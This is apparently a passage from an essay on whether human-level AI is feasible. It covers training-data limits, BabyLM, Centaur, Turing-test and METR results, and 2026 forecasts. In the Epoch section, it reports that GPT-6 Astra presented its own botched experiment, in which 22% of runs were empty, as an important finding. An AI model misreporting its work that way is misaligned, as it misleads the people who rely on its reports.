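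Nesov's forecast was conditional on AI companies not having reliable agents. Investors' willingness to pay depends on what the systems earn, and an agent that did a skilled person's work could justify spending that a chatbot could not. Dettmers sees a danger that expensive data centres will become a liability for investors if better methods improve models more than additional hardware does. But such methods would also make human-level AI cheaper to build.

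## Whether enough data can be had

A larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. By the DeepMind formula, halving the reducible loss takes 11.9 times as much text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Some sceptics even argue that no sample of human behaviour, however large, could be representative.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text several times. At their rate of 0.8 English words per token, that is about 240 trillion words. They gave an 80% probability that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

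A 2022 forecast was that good training text would run out by 2024. It was based on the assumption that about half of all good text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated text, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that models can be trained on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. The date when text runs out therefore depends on how much of it engineers learn to use, as well as on how much people have written.

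Epoch AI reports that the training sets of language models have grown 3.7-fold a year. The table gives its figures for Llama 3 and Qwen3, and later figures from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The figure for GLM-5 comes from *CypherTurn* (2026), a paper about database queries. The last column shows the number of words divided by 100 million, roughly the number a child hears by the early teens.

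| Model | Date | Training tokens | Childhoods of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 120,000 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 288,000 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 124,000 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 228,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | over 32 trillion | over 256,000 |

At the same rate, a child would need more than three million years to hear as many words as DeepSeek-V4's training set contains. The comparison is a little unfair because the model also learns law, medicine, programming and many languages, far more than any teenager knows. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to learn only what a teenager knows.

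If training sets had kept growing 3.7-fold a year, they would have gone from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens to about 165 trillion by June 2026. The later figures in the table are all lower than Qwen3's, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish theirs. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day, so the higher number is doubtful. If growth resumed from 32 trillion at the old rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2028. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about a year longer than one of 300 trillion.

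The limit looks even closer under the DeepMind formula. Halving the part of DeepSeek-V4's loss that depends on data would take about 380 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that companies could continue for a while by enlarging their models without adding data. The gain could equal that from up to a hundredfold increase in computation, after which progress would level off. Both calculations assume that the text and the methods stay as they are.

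### Whether the shortage supports the theorem

In their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues say that the infeasibility of AGI "fits very well with what we observe" and give the shortage of good training data as an example. The shortage is compatible with infeasibility, but it is not evidence for the theorem, because the theorem is about a learner with plenty of perfect data and too little time.

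A data shortage can arise even when the computation is easy. If the learner in the earlier example of fifty switches could make only twenty trials instead of sixty, at least a billion wirings would still fit the results, and the learner could not tell which was right, however much computing power it had. Any demand for data that grows 3.7-fold a year will also exhaust a fixed stock, whether or not the learner is making progress.

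Children become competent speakers and reasoners after about 100 million words, whatever else they rely on, so some learner can manage with that many words. This is evidence against taking the shortage of data as a sign that the problem is intractable. The shortage shows that present methods use data inefficiently.

### Reading the same text again

A company that runs out of new text can train on the same text repeatedly, and many do. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how many times the model trained on each of its sources. A few passes do little harm, but many can lead a model to memorise the text instead of learning its patterns.

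*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) measured this with artificial text generated by a random process with known statistics. One set of models trained on the same 2 million tokens about 65 times. Their loss on new text from the same process fell at first, then rose by an average of 2.0 to 5.4, depending on how random the text was. A rise of 2.0 means the model gives the correct next token about a seventh of the probability it gave before, and a rise of 5.4 means less than a two-hundredth. With 140 million tokens and the same model and training recipe, the loss never rose by more than 0.004.

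Sixty-five passes through a tiny corpus is an extreme case. It shows that repetition can't replace new text indefinitely, but the safe number of passes varies with the model, the text and the training method.

### Synthetic data and practice

Models can also generate training data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Developers have since come to use it routinely. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with a training set of about 8.2 trillion tokens, describes two ways of making it. One uses existing texts to produce worked reasoning and examples of agents carrying out tasks. The other generates informative texts on chosen topics.

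A model that generates its own training data can't add facts it never learned. Such synthetic data add new information only if another source contributes, such as a calculator or a program that tests code. For example, a model can write a million long-division problems and have a calculator supply the answers. This explains why synthetic data worked first in mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning requires even less data from people, because they need to provide only a task and a way to check the result, not examples of how to do it. Kimi K2's developers, for instance, trained the model in real and simulated environments.

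Both methods help with human-level AI more than with human-like AI. A model that practises proofs may become better at them than any person, but it learns nothing about the mistakes people make. In terms of the formal problem, its practice runs are not samples from the distribution of human behaviour.

Practice tasks may also run short. The blogger willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that AI companies are now limited more by data than by computing power, and that they are quickly using up the hard problems that a program can grade. They increasingly pay human experts to write new ones. He estimates that sales of training data total roughly $7 billion a year and expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion a year on it by 2030.

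Even so, he thinks existing methods would be enough to automate most knowledge work if companies collected the right data. He thinks models do worse at accounting than at programming because accountants' work is mostly private or was never written down. He offers this as an impression and doesn't test it. It is plausible, but programming also has an advantage that more records wouldn't give accounting, since a computer can test whether a program works. If he is right, collecting the missing data would be expensive, but companies already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing could pay for it.

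### Training on a child's ration

Since 2023, a yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge has directly tested how much a language model can learn from as many words as a child hears. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

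The organisers supply a corpus that resembles what children hear and read, though entrants may build their own. The 100-million-word version contains 29 million words of speech to and around children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. The rest is adult conversation. Since 2025 the rules have also limited training to 1 billion words, counting repeats, which is ten passes through the full corpus. In 2024, entrants had got better results by making more passes, which favoured teams with more computing power. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) confirms that the same limits apply in 2026.

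One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are lost" and "The keys to the cabinet is lost". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that a model trained on 100 million words scored 85.97% on a test of this kind in Quebec French. In early May 2026, the best score in the competition's new multilingual track was 80.75%, on the English test. The two tests contain different sentences, so the scores don't show that the French model is better. Both scores show that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

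The small models are much weaker in other ways. A ten-year-old can learn a card game from a short explanation, but Charpentier and colleagues found that models with so little training couldn't reliably learn a task from a prompt. They cite earlier research which found that the parts of a network that do this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The organisers had wanted to test the models by putting a task in the prompt, as users do with large models, but had to train each model further on some of the tasks first.

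Progress at 100 million words has also been slow. In 2025, entrants beat the organisers' reference models in the 10-million-word competition, but Charpentier and colleagues report no entrant doing so at 100 million words, where the reference models included a version of the previous year's winner.

### What gives children their advantage

Children see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as roughly 30 tokens. At that rate, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day takes in about 6 billion tokens by sight by age thirteen. That is about fifty times as many as the child gets from words, but less than one five-thousandth of the number DeepSeek-V4 learned from.

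Counting in bits gives the opposite result. By one common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bits in thirteen years. That is about twice what it takes to store 32 trillion tokens of text. But most of those bits are repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

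For the second round of BabyLM, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the organisers released a corpus that combined text with captioned images. No entry that learned from images beat the reference models, and according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), none did in the next round either. This is weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup while a parent talks about it. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the design of the competition may partly explain these results.

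Children can also ask questions, and adults correct them. In 2025 the organisers let entrants train a small model with help from a larger one. In the organisers' own example, the small model read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation, which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters corrected for grammar, coherence and relevance. The small model then trained on the corrected version and learned to prefer it to its own. No entry that used a teacher outperformed the best entry without one. A teacher that only comments on what the small model writes differs greatly from the informant in Angluin's theorem, who answers the learner's questions. The Llama model had also been trained on trillions of tokens, so a success would not have shown that the amount of language a child gets is enough.

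The remaining candidate is inborn bias, the preferences that evolution gave children. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that borrowing from the way children learn language can help a model. The competition's best entries changed the network's design or what it was trained to predict, both of which change its bias. Presenting the material in a deliberate order was the most popular form of borrowing in 2025, but it was less effective. These results give some support to the idea that bias matters most, although the competition has tested senses and interaction only crudely.

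If children's advantage does come from evolution, it has to fit in the six billion bits of the genome. DeepSeek-V4's training text takes up roughly 170,000 times as many bits. Evolution therefore can't have given children anything close to that much information, and an engineer who knew what it did give them could store it on a memory stick. Finding out what it is may still be hard, just as a cipher's key can be hard to find even though it is short.

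### Whether human behaviour has a distribution

All of this assumes that a learner could find out what people do from a large enough sample of human behaviour. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject this assumption in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that AGI would require software that emulates the human brain, and that nobody can write it because the brain is a complex system and no mathematical model can predict such systems accurately enough. They conclude that machine learning has "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

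Their claim rests on two properties of complex systems. One is that they are non-ergodic, which means that averages over many cases or long periods leave out essential information. Suppose gamblers toss a coin each round and either gain 50% of their money or lose 40%. The gamblers' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as they lose, and a win followed by a loss leaves them with 90% of what they had, so most are eventually ruined, which the average doesn't show.

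Complex systems are also non-Markovian, meaning that their next step depends on more than the last one or two. What a man says to his brother at dinner may depend on a quarrel twenty years ago. Human behaviour also changes over time. A complete record of conversations from 2019 would contain almost nothing about the pandemic that people were discussing a year later. So Landgrebe and Smith believe that a system trained on past behaviour has an unrepresentative sample, however large.

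William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, disputes this. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model a complex system from the claim that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim but support only the first. They compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but they offer no proof of that kind. Instead they appeal to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport adds that one of their sources on complex systems, a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, calls such systems algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

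He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith set too high a standard. They say that a machine acting in the real world can't rely on inexact predictions, but people do so all the time. A self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, not provably safe. Every model leaves things out, and he thinks this is necessary, because a mind that attended to everything could never act. He borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who can fly without knowing what each atom of the gas is doing.

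Landgrebe and Smith argue against approximate models because their errors grow exponentially. Rapaport takes this as a hint at NP-hardness, but it sounds more like weather forecasting, where small errors at the start make a forecast useless after a couple of weeks. A weather model can still produce realistic weather after that point, and a machine can similarly talk like a person without predicting what any particular person will say. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he denied that it understood what it said.

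In his reply, he concedes that they may have shown that neural networks trained on statistics can't reach AGI by themselves. He hopes instead to combine such networks with programs that reason by explicit rules. The dispute here is about building AGI by machine learning, so his concession covers most of it.

A better reply is that children also learn from a small, unrepresentative sample of behaviour that comes from the same changing source, yet they go on to cope with pandemics and new technologies. A learner can do this if it picks up regularities that hold when situations change. For example, someone who has worked out a lamp's wiring can predict when the lamp will be on, even if people start to use the switches differently. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that human competence contains too few such regularities, or that only living things can learn them.

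A more modest version of the claim is harder to dismiss. The text that companies can collect misrepresents human life because it contains little of what people do but don't write down. Models trained on it may fail in situations it doesn't cover, and more text of the same kind won't necessarily help. This is a reason to collect different data, but it doesn't make AGI impossible.

### Why the two arguments can't be added together

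A sceptic cannot strengthen the case by citing both the Ingenia Theorem and Landgrebe and Smith, because their assumptions conflict. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour has a fixed distribution, that a computation generates it, and that Ingenia can draw perfect samples from it. Landgrebe and Smith say that there is no such distribution and that human beings are not machines of any kind. If they are right, AI-by-Learning does not describe the engineer's task, and a theorem about it has no bearing on AGI. Their main premise is false, however, if van Rooij and colleagues' assumptions are right.

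The sceptic can still present the two arguments as a dilemma. Van Rooij and colleagues grant their assumptions only for the sake of argument, so they could say that AGI is infeasible if human behaviour has a suitable distribution and at least as hard to build if it doesn't. This is logically consistent, but each argument must then be sound on its own. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a suitable distribution exists, and gives each argument a 30% chance of being sound if its assumption holds. The chance that either argument succeeds is then only 30%, because at most one of them can apply. Two independent arguments, each with a 30% chance of being sound, would give a 51% chance that at least one is.

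## What the argument predicts and what current systems do

Van Rooij and colleagues also make three predictions about actual AI systems, and engineers have built much stronger systems since 2024.

- Within the next few decades or so, no AI system will be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a human mind.
- The systems that engineers do build will not capture human behaviour "even approximately". However much they improve, they will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations".
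- A system that seems human-like will turn out to behave in a qualitatively different way once somebody tests it rigorously and without bias.

### What could count against the predictions

No test of an existing system can confirm or refute the Ingenia Theorem, because the theorem is about how the work of learning grows as situations get longer, and any test uses situations of limited length. But the predictions go beyond the theorem, so they can be tested separately.

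A prediction about the next few decades is hard to test before they are over. Someone who thinks the engineering is difficult but feasible, and so expects human-level AI in 2060, also expects none in 2030. Its absence in 2030 would barely help decide between that view and the claim that AGI is infeasible. A success would be much more informative, but the article specifies no test that a system would have to pass to count as a success.

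Whether systems will fail even to approximate human behaviour, as claimed, depends on what counts as approximating it. In the formal problem, a program only has to do slightly better than chance, and a chatbot that always gives the same reply can do that. A system can also be "wrong in exponentially many situations" and still rarely make mistakes. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible situations of 800 bits, so a system that went wrong in one out of a trillion would be wrong in about 2⁷⁶⁰ of them, but few users would ever see it make a mistake.

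Anyone can check the prediction that AI systems stop seeming human-like under rigorous tests. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that people who find their AI very human-like are not testing it critically enough. If every pass is taken to show that the test was too easy, no result can count against the prediction. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the tests before they see any results and by giving the same tests to people. Given enough trials, a tester can tell any two people apart, so the question is whether a system differs from people more than people differ from one another.

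### A model trained on psychology experiments

A model called Centaur is probably the closest anyone has come to carrying out Dr. Ingenia's project. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into a plain-text data set of more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. A typical entry describes two slot machines, then lists which one a participant played in each round and how much it paid. The entries are situation-behaviour pairs, much like the ones Ingenia collects.

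The researchers started with Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on to predict the participants' choices. They set aside the data from some participants in each experiment for testing. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama model and with formulas psychologists devised for particular kinds of experiment. The last column converts the average loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the choices people actually made.

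| Model | Average loss | Probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' formulas | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur also predicted choices well in some experiments that differed from those in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another gave participants three options instead of two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover.

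This is a harder test than the one in AI-by-Learning, because Centaur had to estimate how likely people were to make each choice, not just pick something a human might do. It did so better than theories psychologists had built for the purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that trained systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. But these tests cover a tiny part of human life. Federico Adolfi, who co-wrote the 2024 article, told the magazine *Science* that the experiments were a grain of sand compared with the whole of cognition.

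Other critics found that Centaur behaves unlike people on different tests. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur could repeat up to 256. In a reaction-time test, they could get it to report response times of one millisecond, which is far too fast for a human nervous system. Because Centaur fails these tests by being too good, the results are evidence that it isn't human-like, but not that it falls short of human level.

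Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions in several experiments. In one version, they told Centaur always to give a particular answer. A person would obey, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, and did so better than the psychologists' formulas. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in earlier choices instead of on the instructions.

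Such patterns are very useful in the main test, because Centaur is given everything a participant has done so far. Someone who has played the left-hand machine nine times in a row will probably play it again, and a model can predict this from the repetition alone. Simulating a participant from start to finish is harder, because the model has to continue from its own choices. Binz and colleagues tried this too, and in one gambling game the simulated players scored about as many points as real ones. But Namazova and colleagues (2025) found in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from human behaviour, even though its predictions are accurate.

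Centaur is good evidence for the prediction that human-likeness fades under harder tests, but much weaker evidence for van Rooij and colleagues' explanation, which is that learning human behaviour is intractable. If that were why Centaur failed, one would expect improvements to require infeasible amounts of computation or data as situations grew richer. None of the critics measured this. An engineer could limit Centaur's memory to seven digits with a few lines of code, but the model would not have learned that limit from samples.

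### Five minutes of conversation

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine could show its intelligence by passing for a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 284 participants. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. In some trials the researchers told the program to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

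| Program | Told to play the character? | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

If a program imitated people perfectly, the judges could only guess, and would choose it as the human half the time. Llama's 56% was not significantly different from that. The judges chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time, so its behaviour did differ from people's, in some way that the judges mistook for a sign of being human.

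ELIZA's score supports the 2024 article's warning that people are easily fooled. ELIZA mostly turned the user's own statements into questions, yet almost a quarter of the judges who talked to it took it for the human. Five minutes of small talk is also a weak test of a mind. A longer conversation would give judges more time for the methods that worked best, which were saying something bizarre and trying the tricks people use to make chatbots break their rules.

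Even so, passing for a person for five minutes takes far more than the slight advantage over chance that the formal problem requires.

### Errors that people rarely make

Another way to test whether a system is human-like is to look at its mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions from Google that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

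The scores of the five best models depended on what counted as success. When one right answer in four tries was enough, they scored 100%. On a single try they scored between 96% and 98%. When they had to be right every time, on repeated attempts and on the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Some weaker models scored as much as 80 percentage points lower under the strictest standard than under the most lenient. This supports a complaint in the 2024 article that people call a model "accurate" without saying by which measure and on which data.

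Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with questions about text or symbols, presumably because a model that has misread a picture bases its reasoning on the misreading.

The results show that the best models still make mistakes that hardly any person would make, as van Rooij and colleagues predicted. Kelly and colleagues started with only those questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, and kept the ones where a failure would look absurd to a person. This selection makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it exaggerates how common such mistakes are in ordinary use. If the best models get 96% or more of such questions right on one try, they are not vastly worse than people on these tasks.

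### Human-level work in late 2026

Human-level performance is easier to measure than human-likeness, because a tester can judge the work without knowing how a person would have done it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt most of them, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

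*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable results. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

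A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also found that models do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

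The latest METR tests include tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

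In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) tested whether models could do Epoch AI's own work, grading them on what the group expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every task would still have needed correction, because an employee who met 65% of the requirements would have to do the work again.

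Some of the failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about what those models could do. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

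A month later Epoch AI tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

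These tests somewhat understate what the models can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If tasks are removed once models master them, the remaining collection will always consist of work the models can't yet do.

Companies report higher scores on benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of the ability to solve arbitrary new problems. But the model with these scores met only 65% of Epoch's requirements. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for the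 benchmarks.

### A proof that no person wrote

AI systems have also done work that no human had managed. For decades mathematicians did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds, and there was a million-dollar prize for the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to a Live Science article from that month, *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

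The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute bears on how much of the idea came from the agents, but not on whether the proof is correct.

Kelly and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes result at the start of their article to show how uneven AI systems are. The same generation of models can help settle a famous problem and also miscount coffee mugs. No person has that combination of abilities, so the systems are clearly unlike humans, even though they have exceeded the human level at some things.

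### Why human-level work may fall outside the theorem

The proof is also an example of work that doesn't require imitating anyone. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person, and no mathematician solves problems that way. A program checked the proof, so OpenAI didn't need a sample of human behaviour.

The agents may even have failed by the definition in AI-by-Learning. People given the problem and asked for a solution within four days would guess, apologise, or write down a mistaken proof. The set of human behaviours for that situation may contain no correct proof, in which case producing one counts as an error. A system can therefore move further from the formal goal as it becomes more capable, and a theorem about the difficulty of reaching that goal doesn't limit how capable the system can become.

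A machine with human-level ability in every domain would have to predict human behaviour to some extent, because teachers, negotiators and nurses have to anticipate what others will do. A sceptic can therefore answer that the machine would have to learn human behaviour after all. But it would only have to predict behaviour about as well as people in these jobs do, which is much less than reproducing it. Teachers often misjudge what their pupils have understood, and a negotiator who could predict every move of the other side would be superhuman.

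The pattern of the 2026 results gives the sceptic a better argument. Models have improved fastest where a program can check the answer, and they do worst at tasks such as choosing a research direction or designing a useful test. For those tasks engineers have to rely more on examples and judgements from people, which makes their problem more like Ingenia's. If most human work is like this, rapid progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of how well models will do the rest.

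However, a simpler explanation doesn't involve intractability. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning works well when success is easy to check and is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to appear. A company that tries out research directions may wait months to learn which was right. That makes training slow and expensive, but how much depends on the task, and models are improving at such work too. If they stopped improving at it for many years, despite much more money and data, the sceptic's explanation would become more plausible.

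### The record of forecasts

Forecasters who followed AI closely have mostly underestimated its progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

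Extending a trend has worked fairly well by comparison. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Because recent progress seemed faster, Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the horizon would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours.

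The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's original collection contained few long tasks. By November the figure was 27 hours, well within that interval, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Forecasters are more cautious about the more distant future. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

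The survey asked about every such occupation, so these dates depend on whichever one AI masters last. Todd's results therefore don't show that these dates are too late as well, though they may be. A system could be far ahead of schedule in mathematics and still be decades away from being a better judge or therapist than nearly all the professionals.

If METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. This calculation assumes that companies continue to find the computing power, data and better methods that have sustained the trend, and it applies only to tasks like those METR uses. It deserves some weight in forecasts for the next year or two and much less in forecasts for 2050.

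### How far a proof should move a forecast

A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2050 should barely change that estimate after reading the proof of the Ingenia Theorem. Evidence should change a forecast only if it would be more likely in one possible future than in the other. According to the theorem, no fast method can learn every sampleable distribution, and this is true whether or not engineers succeed by 2050.

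The forecaster might still allow for the possibility of a repair to the argument. To affect the forecast, a repaired proof would have to apply to human behaviour, show that the computation needed at realistic sizes is out of reach, and cover human-level systems that don't imitate people. If the forecaster gives such a proof a 5% chance, and human-level AI a 60% chance otherwise, the forecast falls to 57%. With a 20% chance of such a proof, it falls to 48%. Readers who find Guerzhoy's objections convincing will put the chance of such a proof closer to 5%, or lower.

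The theorem also contains no dates, so the phrase "within the next few decades or so" must come from somewhere else, such as the authors' view of how far existing systems are from a human mind. Trends and tests of actual systems bear directly on that view. Radboud University's 2026 announcement also gives no measure of how close to a human mind a system would have to come.

That makes the prediction hard to score the way Todd scored the others. The Ingenia Theorem doesn't imply a particular FrontierMath result, length of software task or share of Epoch's requirements for any year. To forecast AI progress with it, someone would first have to say which measurable ability will stop improving, and at about what level.
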